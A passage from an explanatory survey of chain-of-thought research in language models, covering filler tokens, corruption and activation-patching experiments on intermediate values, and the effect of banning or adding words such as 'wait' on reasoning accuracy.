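where λ is less than 1. Shi and colleagues found that this pushes many near-zero values inside the first layer away from zero. Making that change directly, without adding any tokens, produced similar gains. The gains are fragile, however. The researchers tuned the amount of filler, and one model that scored 72.4% without filler scored 75.0% with slashes but only 69.6% with question marks.

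This mechanism can't explain the gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, where filler before the question didn't help. Redirecting attention doesn't reliably help either. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that inserting commas into a text improved small models' predictions, but making the models attend more to existing function tokens did not. The paper attributes the improvement to information that builds up in the hidden states at the commas.

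The filler's position also affects whether the model answers at all. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) placed filler either just before or just after the cue "Answer:". Both arrangements add the same number of positions after the question, but accuracy fell sharply when the filler came after the cue, because the model tended to continue the filler instead of answering. In one example from a small Gemma model, filler before the cue attended to the key word of a biology question and then to the correct option. This resembles the route in DeepSeek V3, but the researchers did not test whether the answer depended on this attention pattern.

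The best explanation for at least part of the gain in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 is that they do computation about the question while reading the filler. A general change in attention or answering mode would not explain why the donor's particular answer becomes more likely, or why this effect comes mainly from the positions where the lens finds the donor's number. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, a general change is the better explanation. This may reflect a difference between the models, since Qwen3-235B benefits from filler in few settings. Blocking attention from the dots to the question in DeepSeek V3 would show how much of its 30-point gain on equations depends on reading the question at the dots.

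Models might also use ordinary reasoning chains as filler, doing calculations that they don't write down. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested this by replacing each chain with chains of similar length from other questions. The probability of the original answer fell in every model, and the paper concludes that the models were not reasoning invisibly. But a chain from another question also supplies wrong numbers, which could mislead a model even if it does calculate invisibly. The test shows that a chain's content affects the probability of the answer, but not which part of the content is responsible.

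## Do the written intermediate values carry the gain?

In arithmetic and lookup tasks, models usually use the intermediate values they write. When experimenters change a value in a model's own chain, the later steps and the answer tend to change with it. Most studies that seem to contradict this, by showing that wrong values do little harm, changed worked examples or training data rather than the chain the model was writing. The main exception is a maze experiment in which models benefited from writing chains that had nothing to do with the maze.

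### Removing everything but the results

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, compare the values in a chain to variables in a program, which store a result until a later instruction needs it. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on multiplication, using about 90,000 training problems for most number sizes. Without a chain, the model began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. With a chain that followed the multiplication method taught in school, it was nearly always right.

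The researchers then deleted the words from the training chains and trained the model again. The table shows how this changes the chain for 47 × 36 in their format, which multiplies one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right.

| Full chain | After removal |
|---|---|
| Calculate 47×6 | 47×6 |
| 7×6=42, digit 2, carry 4 | 7×6 2 4 |
| 4×6=24, digit 8, carry 2 | 4×6 8 2 |
| Result of 47×6=282 | 47×6=282 |
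| Calculate 47×30 | 47×30 |
| 7×3=21, digit 1, carry 2 | 7×3 1 2 |
| 4×3=12, digit 4, carry 1 | 4×3 4 1 |
| Result of 47×30=1410 | 47×30=1410 |
| Add up partial results: 282+1410 | 282+1410 |
| 282+1410=1692 | 282+1410=1692 |
| The final result is: 47×36=1692 | 47×36=1692 |

In the third line, 4 × 6 is 24, and adding the carried 4 gives 28, so the model writes 8 and carries 2. The shortened chain keeps the 8 and the 2 but drops the words that label them. It also drops the 24, which no later step needs.

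The shortened chains worked about as well as the full ones, and sometimes better, so words such as "digit" and "carry" are unnecessary for a model trained to write without them. But the shortened chains still show which digits each step multiplies, as well as the results. Multiplication is also an unusually easy case for dropping words. In a word problem, the words show what each number refers to, which may be why wordy chains kept an advantage when Wang and Reid hid every number.

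### Storing results in vectors

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the results have to be written as digits. They replaced each step such as "7×6 2 4" with one latent token, a vector that the model produces and reads back in place of a word. The vector has 20 entries, ten for the digit and ten for the carry. For this step, the entries for "digit 2" and "carry 4" are 1 and the rest are 0. Partial products such as 282 stayed in ordinary digits.

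Accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with full chains. The researchers repeated the test on a grid puzzle, in which the model moves only right or down and looks for the path with the largest sum. The chain for this puzzle is a second grid of running totals, so it has no words to remove. Each total adds the cell's own number to the larger of the totals above it and to its left:

| Numbers in the grid | Running totals |
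|---|---|
| 15, 5 | 15, 20 |
| 41, 61 | 56, 117 |

Here the 117 is 61 plus the larger of 56 and 20. On 4-by-5 grids, storing the totals in latent tokens lowered accuracy by 9%, perhaps because the vectors had to hold larger numbers.

These models still recorded every value because their training specified what each vector should contain. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a small model that could store anything in six vectors before answering. The task was to start from a number and repeatedly multiply by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. The model's hidden states contained all the intermediate values for two or three rounds, but usually only the last one or two were readable for four or more.

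Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic, which can make earlier values irrelevant. For instance, if the next input is 10, 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the difference between them no longer matters. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, nearly every step preserved the difference between earlier values. The model became less accurate, and its intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

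### Changing a stored value

A value could appear in every successful chain without affecting the answer. To test whether the values have an effect, Zhu and colleagues let their trained model write a full chain, replaced one number at random, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They compared the result with a simulation that computed the remaining steps correctly from the new number. In the example above, changing the first carry from 4 to 5 should turn 282 into 292 and the answer into 1,702.

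For products of two four-digit numbers, the model's result matched the simulation in 7,383 of 9,999 cases (74%). In one case, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the model's result for 8493 × 7 from 59,451 to 59,471, which is correct given the new carry.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Result matched the simulation | 7,383 |
| Model took a shortcut | 1,291 |
| Model added the partial products wrongly | 767 |
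| Partial product did not match its digits | 496 |
| Other errors | 62 |

In a shortcut, the model writes a value but does not use it. In one chain, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote 7967000 as the result. It had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1 rather than assemble the digits it had just written.

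Shortcuts account for 13% of all cases. The addition errors are weaker evidence that the model ignores values, because it may have tried to use the altered number and miscalculated. The 74% is not a pure measure of use either, because the researchers could also replace the final product, which the model then only had to copy.

The match rate was higher on the grid puzzle. The model may have produced some of those matches without using the changed total, because changing a total that is not on the best path can leave the answer the same.

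### How much work fits between two values

A model can skip writing some intermediate values, but not too many. On 5-by-5 grids, Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring latent tokens, so the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between stored values instead of one. They then trained linear probes to read the next value from the hidden states just before it.

Merging made the next value much harder to read. It had little effect on totals of one or two digits, but for larger totals the probes were almost never right. The researchers conclude that the model can do only a limited amount of calculation between stored values. However, these totals differ in position as well as size, since the small ones occur near the top-left corner, where there are few paths to compare.

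Such a limit fits the depth argument from complexity theory. The next value became readable only from around layer 20, so the model needed many of its layers even for one step. The limit also fits the parity experiments by Amiri and colleagues, in which small models could skip one or two results at a time but not many more.

### Four places to change a value

The studies that seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues differ in where they change the value. The table shows four possibilities for the baker's problem, in which 4 trays of 12 rolls make 48.

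| Where the change is | What the experimenter does | Does it test whether the model uses its own values? |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Puts a wrong sum into another solved problem in the prompt | No, the model can still write 48 |
| Training chains | Trains the model on many chains with wrong sums | Not directly, because it depends on what the model learns to write |
| The model's own chain | Changes 48 to 50 and lets the model continue | Yes |
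| Hidden states | Leaves 48 in the text but replaces its hidden state with one from a chain containing 50 | Yes |

This difference may explain why the errors Jin and colleagues put in worked examples did little harm to arithmetic, while the errors Wang and Reid put in the chain for the question itself clearly lowered accuracy.

### Wrong values in worked examples

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed the worked examples in prompts for a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The table gives the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

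| What the examples contain | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1% |
| Normal chains | 27.4% |
| Chains with Greek letters instead of numbers | 25.7% |
| Chains with wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4% |
| Chains without the equations | 21.5% |
| Equations without the words | 10.0% |

Correct numbers in the examples hardly mattered, but the new question still contained ordinary numbers that the model could calculate with. An example with Greek letters shows that a solution starts with the quantities in the story and combines them step by step, which may be all the model needs from it. Equations without words gave no gain, probably because the model had to turn the whole story into an equation at once, as in the similar test by Wei and colleagues.

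Wrong content in examples can also mislead the model about the task. In one set of questions, the model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible, which depends on whether the athlete and the activity belong to the same sport. Accuracy was 71.1% with answers only and 93.7% with normal chains. When the chains named the wrong sports, accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly below guessing. Wrong content can therefore be harmless or very harmful, depending on what the model infers from the examples.

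### Corrupted training chains

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Training on the original chains raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. The researchers then repeated the training with altered chains.

| Training chains | Average score |
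|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Original chains | 66.3% |
| Chains that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The paper concludes that a chain's structure matters more than the content of its steps. This reasonably describes what the model needs from its training data, but it doesn't show that the values in the chains it generates are unimportant.

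Even with 70% of the digits replaced, the correct digit is still the most common one in each place in the training data. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so the correct digit appears in a given place about 37% of the time (30% + 7%) and each wrong digit about 7% of the time. Little in this data would make a model that could already do arithmetic unlearn it. When every digit is replaced, the correct digit is no more likely than any other, and the score falls far below that of the untrained model.

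We would expect this collapse if the model learned to write random values and its answers depended on them. But the researchers may have randomised the digits in the final answers too, since they mention leaving the solutions intact only when describing the changes to whole steps. In that case, the model might simply have learned to give random answers.

Shuffling keeps all the correct values but puts many of them after the steps that depend on them. Shuffling removed the whole gain, and the trained model referred to earlier calculations it had never made. This fits the intermediate-value explanation, in which a value helps only if it comes before the step that uses it. But shuffling also teaches the model to write incoherent text, so the order of the values may not be the only cause of the lost gain.

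### Chains from the wrong maze

The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from *Beyond Semantics* by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), who trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze. Before giving the path, the models wrote a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The record lists each cell that the search considers, with its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance to the goal. A program can check all of these intermediate values.

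The researchers trained some models on correct records and others on swapped ones, in which each maze came with the record of a different maze. They trained every model on 500,000 mazes and then briefly with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on new mazes of the same type.

| Mazes | Training records | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 89.6% |
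| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% |

On mazes without loops, a model trained to give only the path scored 10.0%. Swapped records therefore produced at least as large a gain as correct ones, even though the models trained on them never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. Accuracy can also rise while the values get worse. For the model trained on correct records of mazes with loops, the share of correct answers with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4% after reinforcement learning.

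The models' own chains were also wrong, so a change to the training data alone doesn't explain this result. It shows that a model can gain from writing a long chain without correct intermediate values. The models may have used the chain as filler, working out the path in their hidden states while they wrote. Search records can run to thousands of tokens, which gave them room to do this. Pfau and colleagues found that small models can learn to use dots in a similar way, and while reading dots, DeepSeek V3 holds values that it never writes.

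Alternatively, the records may contain useful information in a form that the checking program doesn't recognise. The program also rejects any record with even one illegal step. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right. Training the same models with the records replaced by an equal number of dots would show whether the records' content contributes to accuracy.

The maze result is compatible with the multiplication result. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on chains in which every value was useful, and it learned to rely on them. A model trained on records of other mazes can't rely on those records, so it must find the path another way. A further experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues supports this reading. Accuracy fell when they swapped some of the training records, then rose again as the swapped share approached 100%. A model trained on the mixture may not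 have learned to use the records reliably or to find the path without them.

### Mistakes in the model's own chain

Lanham and colleagues ran two tests on their assistant model's chains, which averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the assistant for an answer. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the assistant then wrote the rest of the chain and answered.

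In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The altered sentence in the assistant's chain changed 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the wrong number from its chain even though the correct one was still in the question.

Each test has a summary score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of cuts or mistakes after which the answer changed.

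| Questions | Gain from chain, in points | Truncation | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Mistakes in the chain did little harm on easy science questions, but even a correct chain barely helped there, because the assistant answered 96% of them correctly without one. On algebra, where the chain helped most, mistakes changed the answer most often. However, a model can depend on a chain while barely benefiting from it. On LogiQA, mistakes changed about three answers in ten, but the correct chain raised accuracy by only one point.

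An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the altered value. The model may have noticed and corrected the mistake, settled on an answer before that point, or found the same information elsewhere. Nikankin and colleagues altered a single step in four ways, including deleting it, while keeping the rest of the chain. All four changes had similar effects. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since the model can often recover the correct answer from other steps even when the altered step was important.

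Dependence on the chain also varies between models. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model still favoured the correct answer. The margin is the score of the correct token minus that of the best wrong one, and

loss = (original margin − margin after the change) ÷ |original margin| × 100

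On GSM8K, the average loss was 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, it was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52 for Gemma. The negative value means Gemma favoured the correct answer more strongly after the change, although it had solved 99% of the puzzles with the full chain.

These figures overstate what a wrong value does by itself, because the method also deletes the later steps. If we changed the baker's 48 to 50 and cut the chain there, the model would lose the 18 as well. The mistake test of Lanham and colleagues isolates the wrong value better, because the assistant could continue from the error. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss may mean either that the model barely relied on the altered step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

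### When the chain contains the answer

A model can copy its answer from a last line such as "The answer is 3", which can distort a corruption experiment in two opposite ways. If the experimenter changes an intermediate value from 48 to 50 but leaves the last line alone, the model may still answer 3, and the intermediate value seems unimportant. If the experimenter corrupts the last line, accuracy falls sharply, and the final step seems to produce most of the gain.

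*The Last Word Often Wins* measured this effect on 300 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Corrupting the last third of each chain lowered accuracy by 76 points. After the researcher removed only the sentence that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Most of the apparent importance of the final steps therefore came from the stated answer. The remaining 4 points don't measure the value of the calculations in those steps, because the model could redo them from the intact earlier steps.

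In another test, the chains contained correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. The largest models may therefore make this error much less often, although these results cover only a few model families.

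Earlier values can matter a great deal when a chain doesn't state the answer. The same paper includes 60 artificial problems with chains whose first steps extract the quantities from the question and whose last steps don't give the result. Corrupting the first third of these chains lowered accuracy by 77 points.

Answer copying also complicates the truncation test. Lanham and colleagues note that the assistant almost always stated its answer near the end of the chain. On algebra, its answers from truncated chains rarely matched those from the full chain until the last two sentences were included. Those sentences may complete the calculation, state its result, or both. The mistake test largely avoids this problem because the assistant writes a new ending after the error.

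### Changing the hidden state behind a written value

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared editing the reasoning text with changing the model's hidden states. The prompts listed facts about invented names, such as who is related to whom, and asked a question that required two to six lookups. Because the names were invented, the model could not recall the answer from its training data. It wrote the name it found at each step and then the answer.

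For each step, the researchers prepared a substitute name that would lead to a different final answer, so they could check whether the model gave that particular answer rather than just any wrong one. In one condition, they replaced the name in the text, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the other, they left the text unchanged and used activation patching to replace the hidden states at the name with those from a run in which the model had written the substitute.

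| Change, in Qwen3-4B | Model gives the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Name in the text | 88.2% |
| Hidden states at the name, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Same hidden states, placed at random positions | 11.3% |
| Hidden states at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |

Both methods show that the model usually uses the names it writes. Patching worked in early and middle layers but had no effect from layer 20 of 36 onwards, so later positions must read the name from the lower layers. This fits the idea that writing a value down helps because the model can then use it from the first layer.

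Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that text editing overstates how much the model depends on its steps, because the model may just be rereading the altered text. But rereading a written value is the kind of use the intermediate-value explanation is about. The patch may also understate the effect, because it leaves the original name in the layers below the eighth, where later positions can still read it. The true figure for these tasks could therefore be closer to 88% than to 77%.

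The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used the written steps less reliably. Patching a step produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases when a question required two lookups, but in only 29.7% when it required six. In the larger model, the figure stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. These percentages cover only runs in which the model had answered correctly and in the right format: 120 of 250 for the smaller model and 224 of 250 for the larger one.

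## Do words such as "wait" and "therefore" cause gains?

The word "wait" often marks a useful check, but models can usually make the check without it. Banning such words shortens reasoning chains with little loss of accuracy in some models but a clear loss in others. Models can also improve greatly through reinforcement learning while almost never writing "wait". There is less evidence about "therefore", because most of the experiments ban only words that signal doubt.

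### Information peaks

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the points in a reasoning chain where the model's hidden state is most closely related to the correct answer. They ran the correct answer through the model and compared the resulting last-layer hidden state with the one at each token of the chain.

The measure was the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which estimates how strongly two sets of vectors depend on each other. Suppose we have 100 problems. For every pair, we calculate how similar their hidden states are and how similar their correct answers are. Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. HSIC subtracts the averages from both sets of scores, multiplies the two resulting scores for each pair and adds up the products. The result is high if problems with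 similar answers also have similar hidden states, and near zero if the two kinds of similarity are unrelated.

Qian and colleagues call a step a peak if its score is unusually high for its chain:

score > Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the chain's scores lie below Q₁, and a quarter lie above Q₃. If Q₁ is 1.0 and Q₃ is 1.4, a peak is any score above 2.0. In six reasoning models, peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of the steps. The researchers converted the hidden states at the peaks into tokens and often got words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The peaks were weaker in the corresponding models without reasoning training.

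The link between peaks and keywords is weaker than these examples suggest. For QwQ-32B, the frequent words at peaks included "To", "the" and "we". Random scores on a bell curve would cross the threshold about 0.35% of the time, so the 0.5% rate in one of the models is barely above chance. The analysed chains averaged 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests that the researchers stopped at 512 and saw only the beginning of most chains.

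It is also unclear what the scores measure. HSIC needs many pairs of vectors, but the paper plots a separate curve for each question. A single question supplies only one pair per step, and the paper doesn't explain where the others come from.

#### Why a peak is only a correlation

A hidden state that decodes to "Wait" forms before the model writes "Wait", so the word can't have produced the peak. The model might write "Wait" because it already has information about the answer at that point. The word could still affect what follows, but the peak isn't evidence that it does.

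Qian and colleagues also prove that more information about the answer allows fewer errors:

error rate ≤ ½ × (uncertainty about the answer − information in the hidden states)

Both quantities are in bits. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the best possible predictor using hidden states that carry 0.8 bits about the answer has an error rate of at most 10%. The model may use those hidden states less well. At each step, the bound counts only information that earlier hidden states did not contain. The HSIC scores do not exclude that earlier information, so a peak may reflect information the model already had.

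Plain word statistics have the same weakness. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to start a new paragraph with each word. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "Therefore" was 4.1% in correct chains and 1.6% in incorrect ones, while that of "Wait" was 15.4% in correct chains and 25.8% in incorrect ones. These differences could arise without either word affecting accuracy, if the model writes "Wait" more often when it is stuck and "Therefore" more often once it has worked out the answer. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the words cause the difference.

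### Banning the words

Experimenters test whether the words have an effect by setting their probabilities to zero, or close to it, while the model writes. When Qian and colleagues did this with the words they had found at peaks, accuracy on mathematics fell significantly. It hardly changed when they banned the same number of other tokens, chosen at random.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had QwQ-32B write 32 sets of solutions to AIME 2025 problems and listed 17 words based on the reflection words it used most often, including "wait", "but", "check" and "verify". They then banned every token that contained one of these words, apart from accidental matches such as "Ohio". QwQ-32B's average chain on AIME 2025 shrank from 15,240 tokens to 10,548, while its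 accuracy went from 66.7% to 68.0%.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports a similar result from banning eight expressions in a much smaller model. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned a longer list and added two controls. One banned arbitrary ordinary words, and the other banned ordinary words that the model used about as often as the reflection words.

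| Study | Models | Banned words | Token limit | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | From the R1-Distill series and QwQ-32B | Words at peaks, such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" | Not stated | Significant loss |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-32B | 17 words, including "wait", "but" and "check" | 32,768 | −2.2 to +6.0 points on three mathematics competitions |
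| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B | The same 17 | 32,768 | Losses of over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025 |
| *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "Wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but", "okay" | 8,192 | Average of six benchmarks from 41.5% to 40.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B | 31 words, including "wait", "I", "we" and "let" | 4,096 | −5.0 to +2.8 points on four benchmarks |

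Small changes in this table mean little because AIME has only 30 problems a year. Wang and colleagues ran each problem five times, so a change of 2 points is three answers out of 150. The averages for *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* are calculated from its six separate scores, because the paper's printed averages (43.9% and 44.0%) don't match them.

#### Short token limits

A token limit can make a ban look harmless. If unfinished chains count as wrong, then

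accuracy = share of chains that finish × accuracy of the chains that finish

Suppose 60% of a model's chains finish within the token limit and 80% of those are correct, for an overall accuracy of 48%. Banning words such as "wait" shortens the chains, so 80% now finish, but only 60% of those are correct. Overall accuracy is still 48%, although the model reasons less well.

This probably affected the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*. Its responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 7,410 tokens without the ban, close to the limit of 8,192, and 5,694 with it. The share of failures that the paper attributes to excessive reflection and cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%. Accuracy still fell by 1.7 points, so unless this small drop is due to chance, the ban must have harmed some of the reasoning that the limit did not affect.

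The limit was even tighter in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, their smaller model scored only 7.7% without the ban. Random guessing would score higher, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. On GSM8K, where problems need much shorter chains, the ban lowered the two models' accuracy by 3.0 and 1.7 points. The ban raised the larger model's accuracy on the other three benchmarks, where it may have helped more chains finish within the limit.

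Truncation doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 32,768 tokens, about twice the longest average chain in their main experiment, and three models still lost little accuracy under the ban. A short limit also can't easily explain the losses that Qian and colleagues found, because it usually makes a ban look better. It could cause such losses only if the ban made chains longer.

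#### Training and model size

How a model learned to reason may matter more. The three models that coped well in Wang and colleagues' experiments were trained with reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models that lost over 12 points on AIME 2025 were instead distilled, meaning trained on text written by a stronger model. Most of the models that Qian and colleagues studied were also distilled.

A distilled model has learned to imitate chains in which "wait" comes before a correction. If it can't write the word, it may not have learned another way to start a correction. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports only a small loss of accuracy in a distilled model, but its short output limit may have hidden a larger loss. Differences in training and truncation could therefore together explain much of the disagreement.

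This explanation is uncertain because Wang and colleagues compared distilled models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with a reinforcement-learning model of 32 billion. The larger model may do better without the words simply because it can phrase a check in more ways. Training also doesn't explain why Kimi-VL, a small model that reasons about images and had reinforcement learning, lost 7.3 points on a visual reasoning benchmark when Wang and colleagues banned the words. The ban also made its chains 60% shorter.

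#### Different words and different controls

The studies also ban different kinds of word. The peak words include "So", "Since", "If" and "Therefore", which connect a step to its conclusion. The other lists mainly contain words for doubting, checking or changing direction. A model can write mathematics more easily without "hmm" than without "so" and "if". The peak tokens also include punctuation and single characters, which Qian and colleagues removed for a later experiment but don't mention removing for the ban. Some of the harm might come from making ordinary sentences hard to write.

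None of these experiments bans "therefore" by itself. In the baker's chain, such a ban could change "Therefore divide the 18 rolls by 6" to "Divide the 18 rolls by 6", which removes the connective but keeps the operation the model needs.

The control results also conflict. Qian and colleagues found that banning peak words did more harm than banning random tokens, whereas Yu and colleagues found that banning reflection words did less harm than banning ordinary words in all eight token-level comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy was 91.2% with no ban, 89.5% with reflection words banned and 88.4% with equally frequent ordinary words banned.

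The choice of control words may explain this. A token picked at random from a large vocabulary is usually one the model wouldn't have written anyway, so banning it changes nothing. The ordinary words that Yu and colleagues banned included "number", "total" and "given", which are useful in mathematics. Their result shows that reflection words are easier to replace than those words, not that reflection words are useless.

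#### Checks in other words

When Qian and colleagues banned "Wait", the model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead. Yu and colleagues blocked more variants and still found responses in which the model checked its work. In one response to a GSM8K problem, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and changed its answer. They had another language model classify the responses, and almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective responses on GSM8K remained reflective under the ban.

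Banning words is therefore a poor way to measure the value of checking. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have used different words to check its work, or it may not have needed to check. If accuracy falls, the cause may be a missing check or an awkward sentence. Checking seems to matter in some chains, since Wang and Reid found more checks in longer correct chains than in longer wrong ones.

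Fewer checks can also be enough. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B originally did essentially the same algebra five times. With the words banned, it discarded a false solution, tested the remaining one in both equations and stopped.

### Reinforcement learning without "wait"

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's accuracy and its use of "wait" rose together. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted the word in models before and after training to find out whether these changes depend on each other. It examined 18 models that had gone straight from general training to reinforcement learning and had hardly used "wait" beforehand.

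Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18. In the most striking case, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that rise comes from a poor starting score under the prompt format used. Other openings such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait".

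Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training data. Of 14 models that did not use it before developers fine-tuned them on reasoning chains, 13 began to. Kou and colleagues also trained a small model on 512 correct chains containing sentences that began with "Wait", then applied reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word disappeared. Accuracy can also rise as the word becomes more common. In OLMo-3, an open model that already used "wait", a different training recipe raised accuracy from 52.3% to 84.9% and more than doubled the word's frequency.

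These results show that large gains don't require the word, at least on mathematics and in models with up to 32 billion parameters. A model that has learned to use the word may still need it, as the distilled Qwen3 models apparently did.

#### "Wait" as an alarm

"Wait" can still be a meaningful signal. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a correct solution and a copy of it with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

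| OLMo-3 | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The errors made the model write "wait" more often, so something in its processing responded to them before it wrote the word. After reinforcement learning, it responded to more of the errors but also responded more often when there was no error. Hwang and colleagues found "wait" both before and after the point where the probability of the correct answer jumps, so the word can begin either a correction or a recheck of a settled answer.

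In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the hidden state before "wait" rather than the word itself. They averaged the hidden states at tokens just before "wait", often full stops, and at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with reflection. Strengthening it improved accuracy by up to 12%, while weakening it shortened the output by over 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. This suggests the internal state matters more than the printed word. But changing that state probably affects the length and content of the chain as well as the number of checks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of checking.

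### Adding "wait" when a model tries to stop

The best-known evidence that "wait" helps comes from budget forcing. When the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" and lets the model continue. In the baker's problem, the model might reach an answer of 3 bags, receive "Wait" and divide 18 by 6 again.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a small set of reasoning chains and then forced it to continue in this way. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems out of 30. They report that the method can lead the model to check its answer, often fixing incorrect steps.

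This intervention adds reasoning as well as a word, and it gives the model another chance to answer. A good comparison would force the model to continue for the same number of tokens with no added word, or with a neutral one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same method, treats the added "Wait" as optional.

Other words can accompany gains too. Qian and colleagues restarted a Llama-based reasoning model with words from a list of 15, including "So", "Okay", "I" and "To". On GSM8K, the restarted model kept improving at token limits above 1,024, where the unmodified model did not. On AIME 2024, restarting lowered accuracy at some limits and helped only above 6,144 tokens. "So" and "To" don't tell the model to check its work, so these gains fit the idea that much of the improvement comes from further reasoning. However, the results combine all 15 words, so they don't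 show whether some worked better than others.

#### When more "waits" lower accuracy

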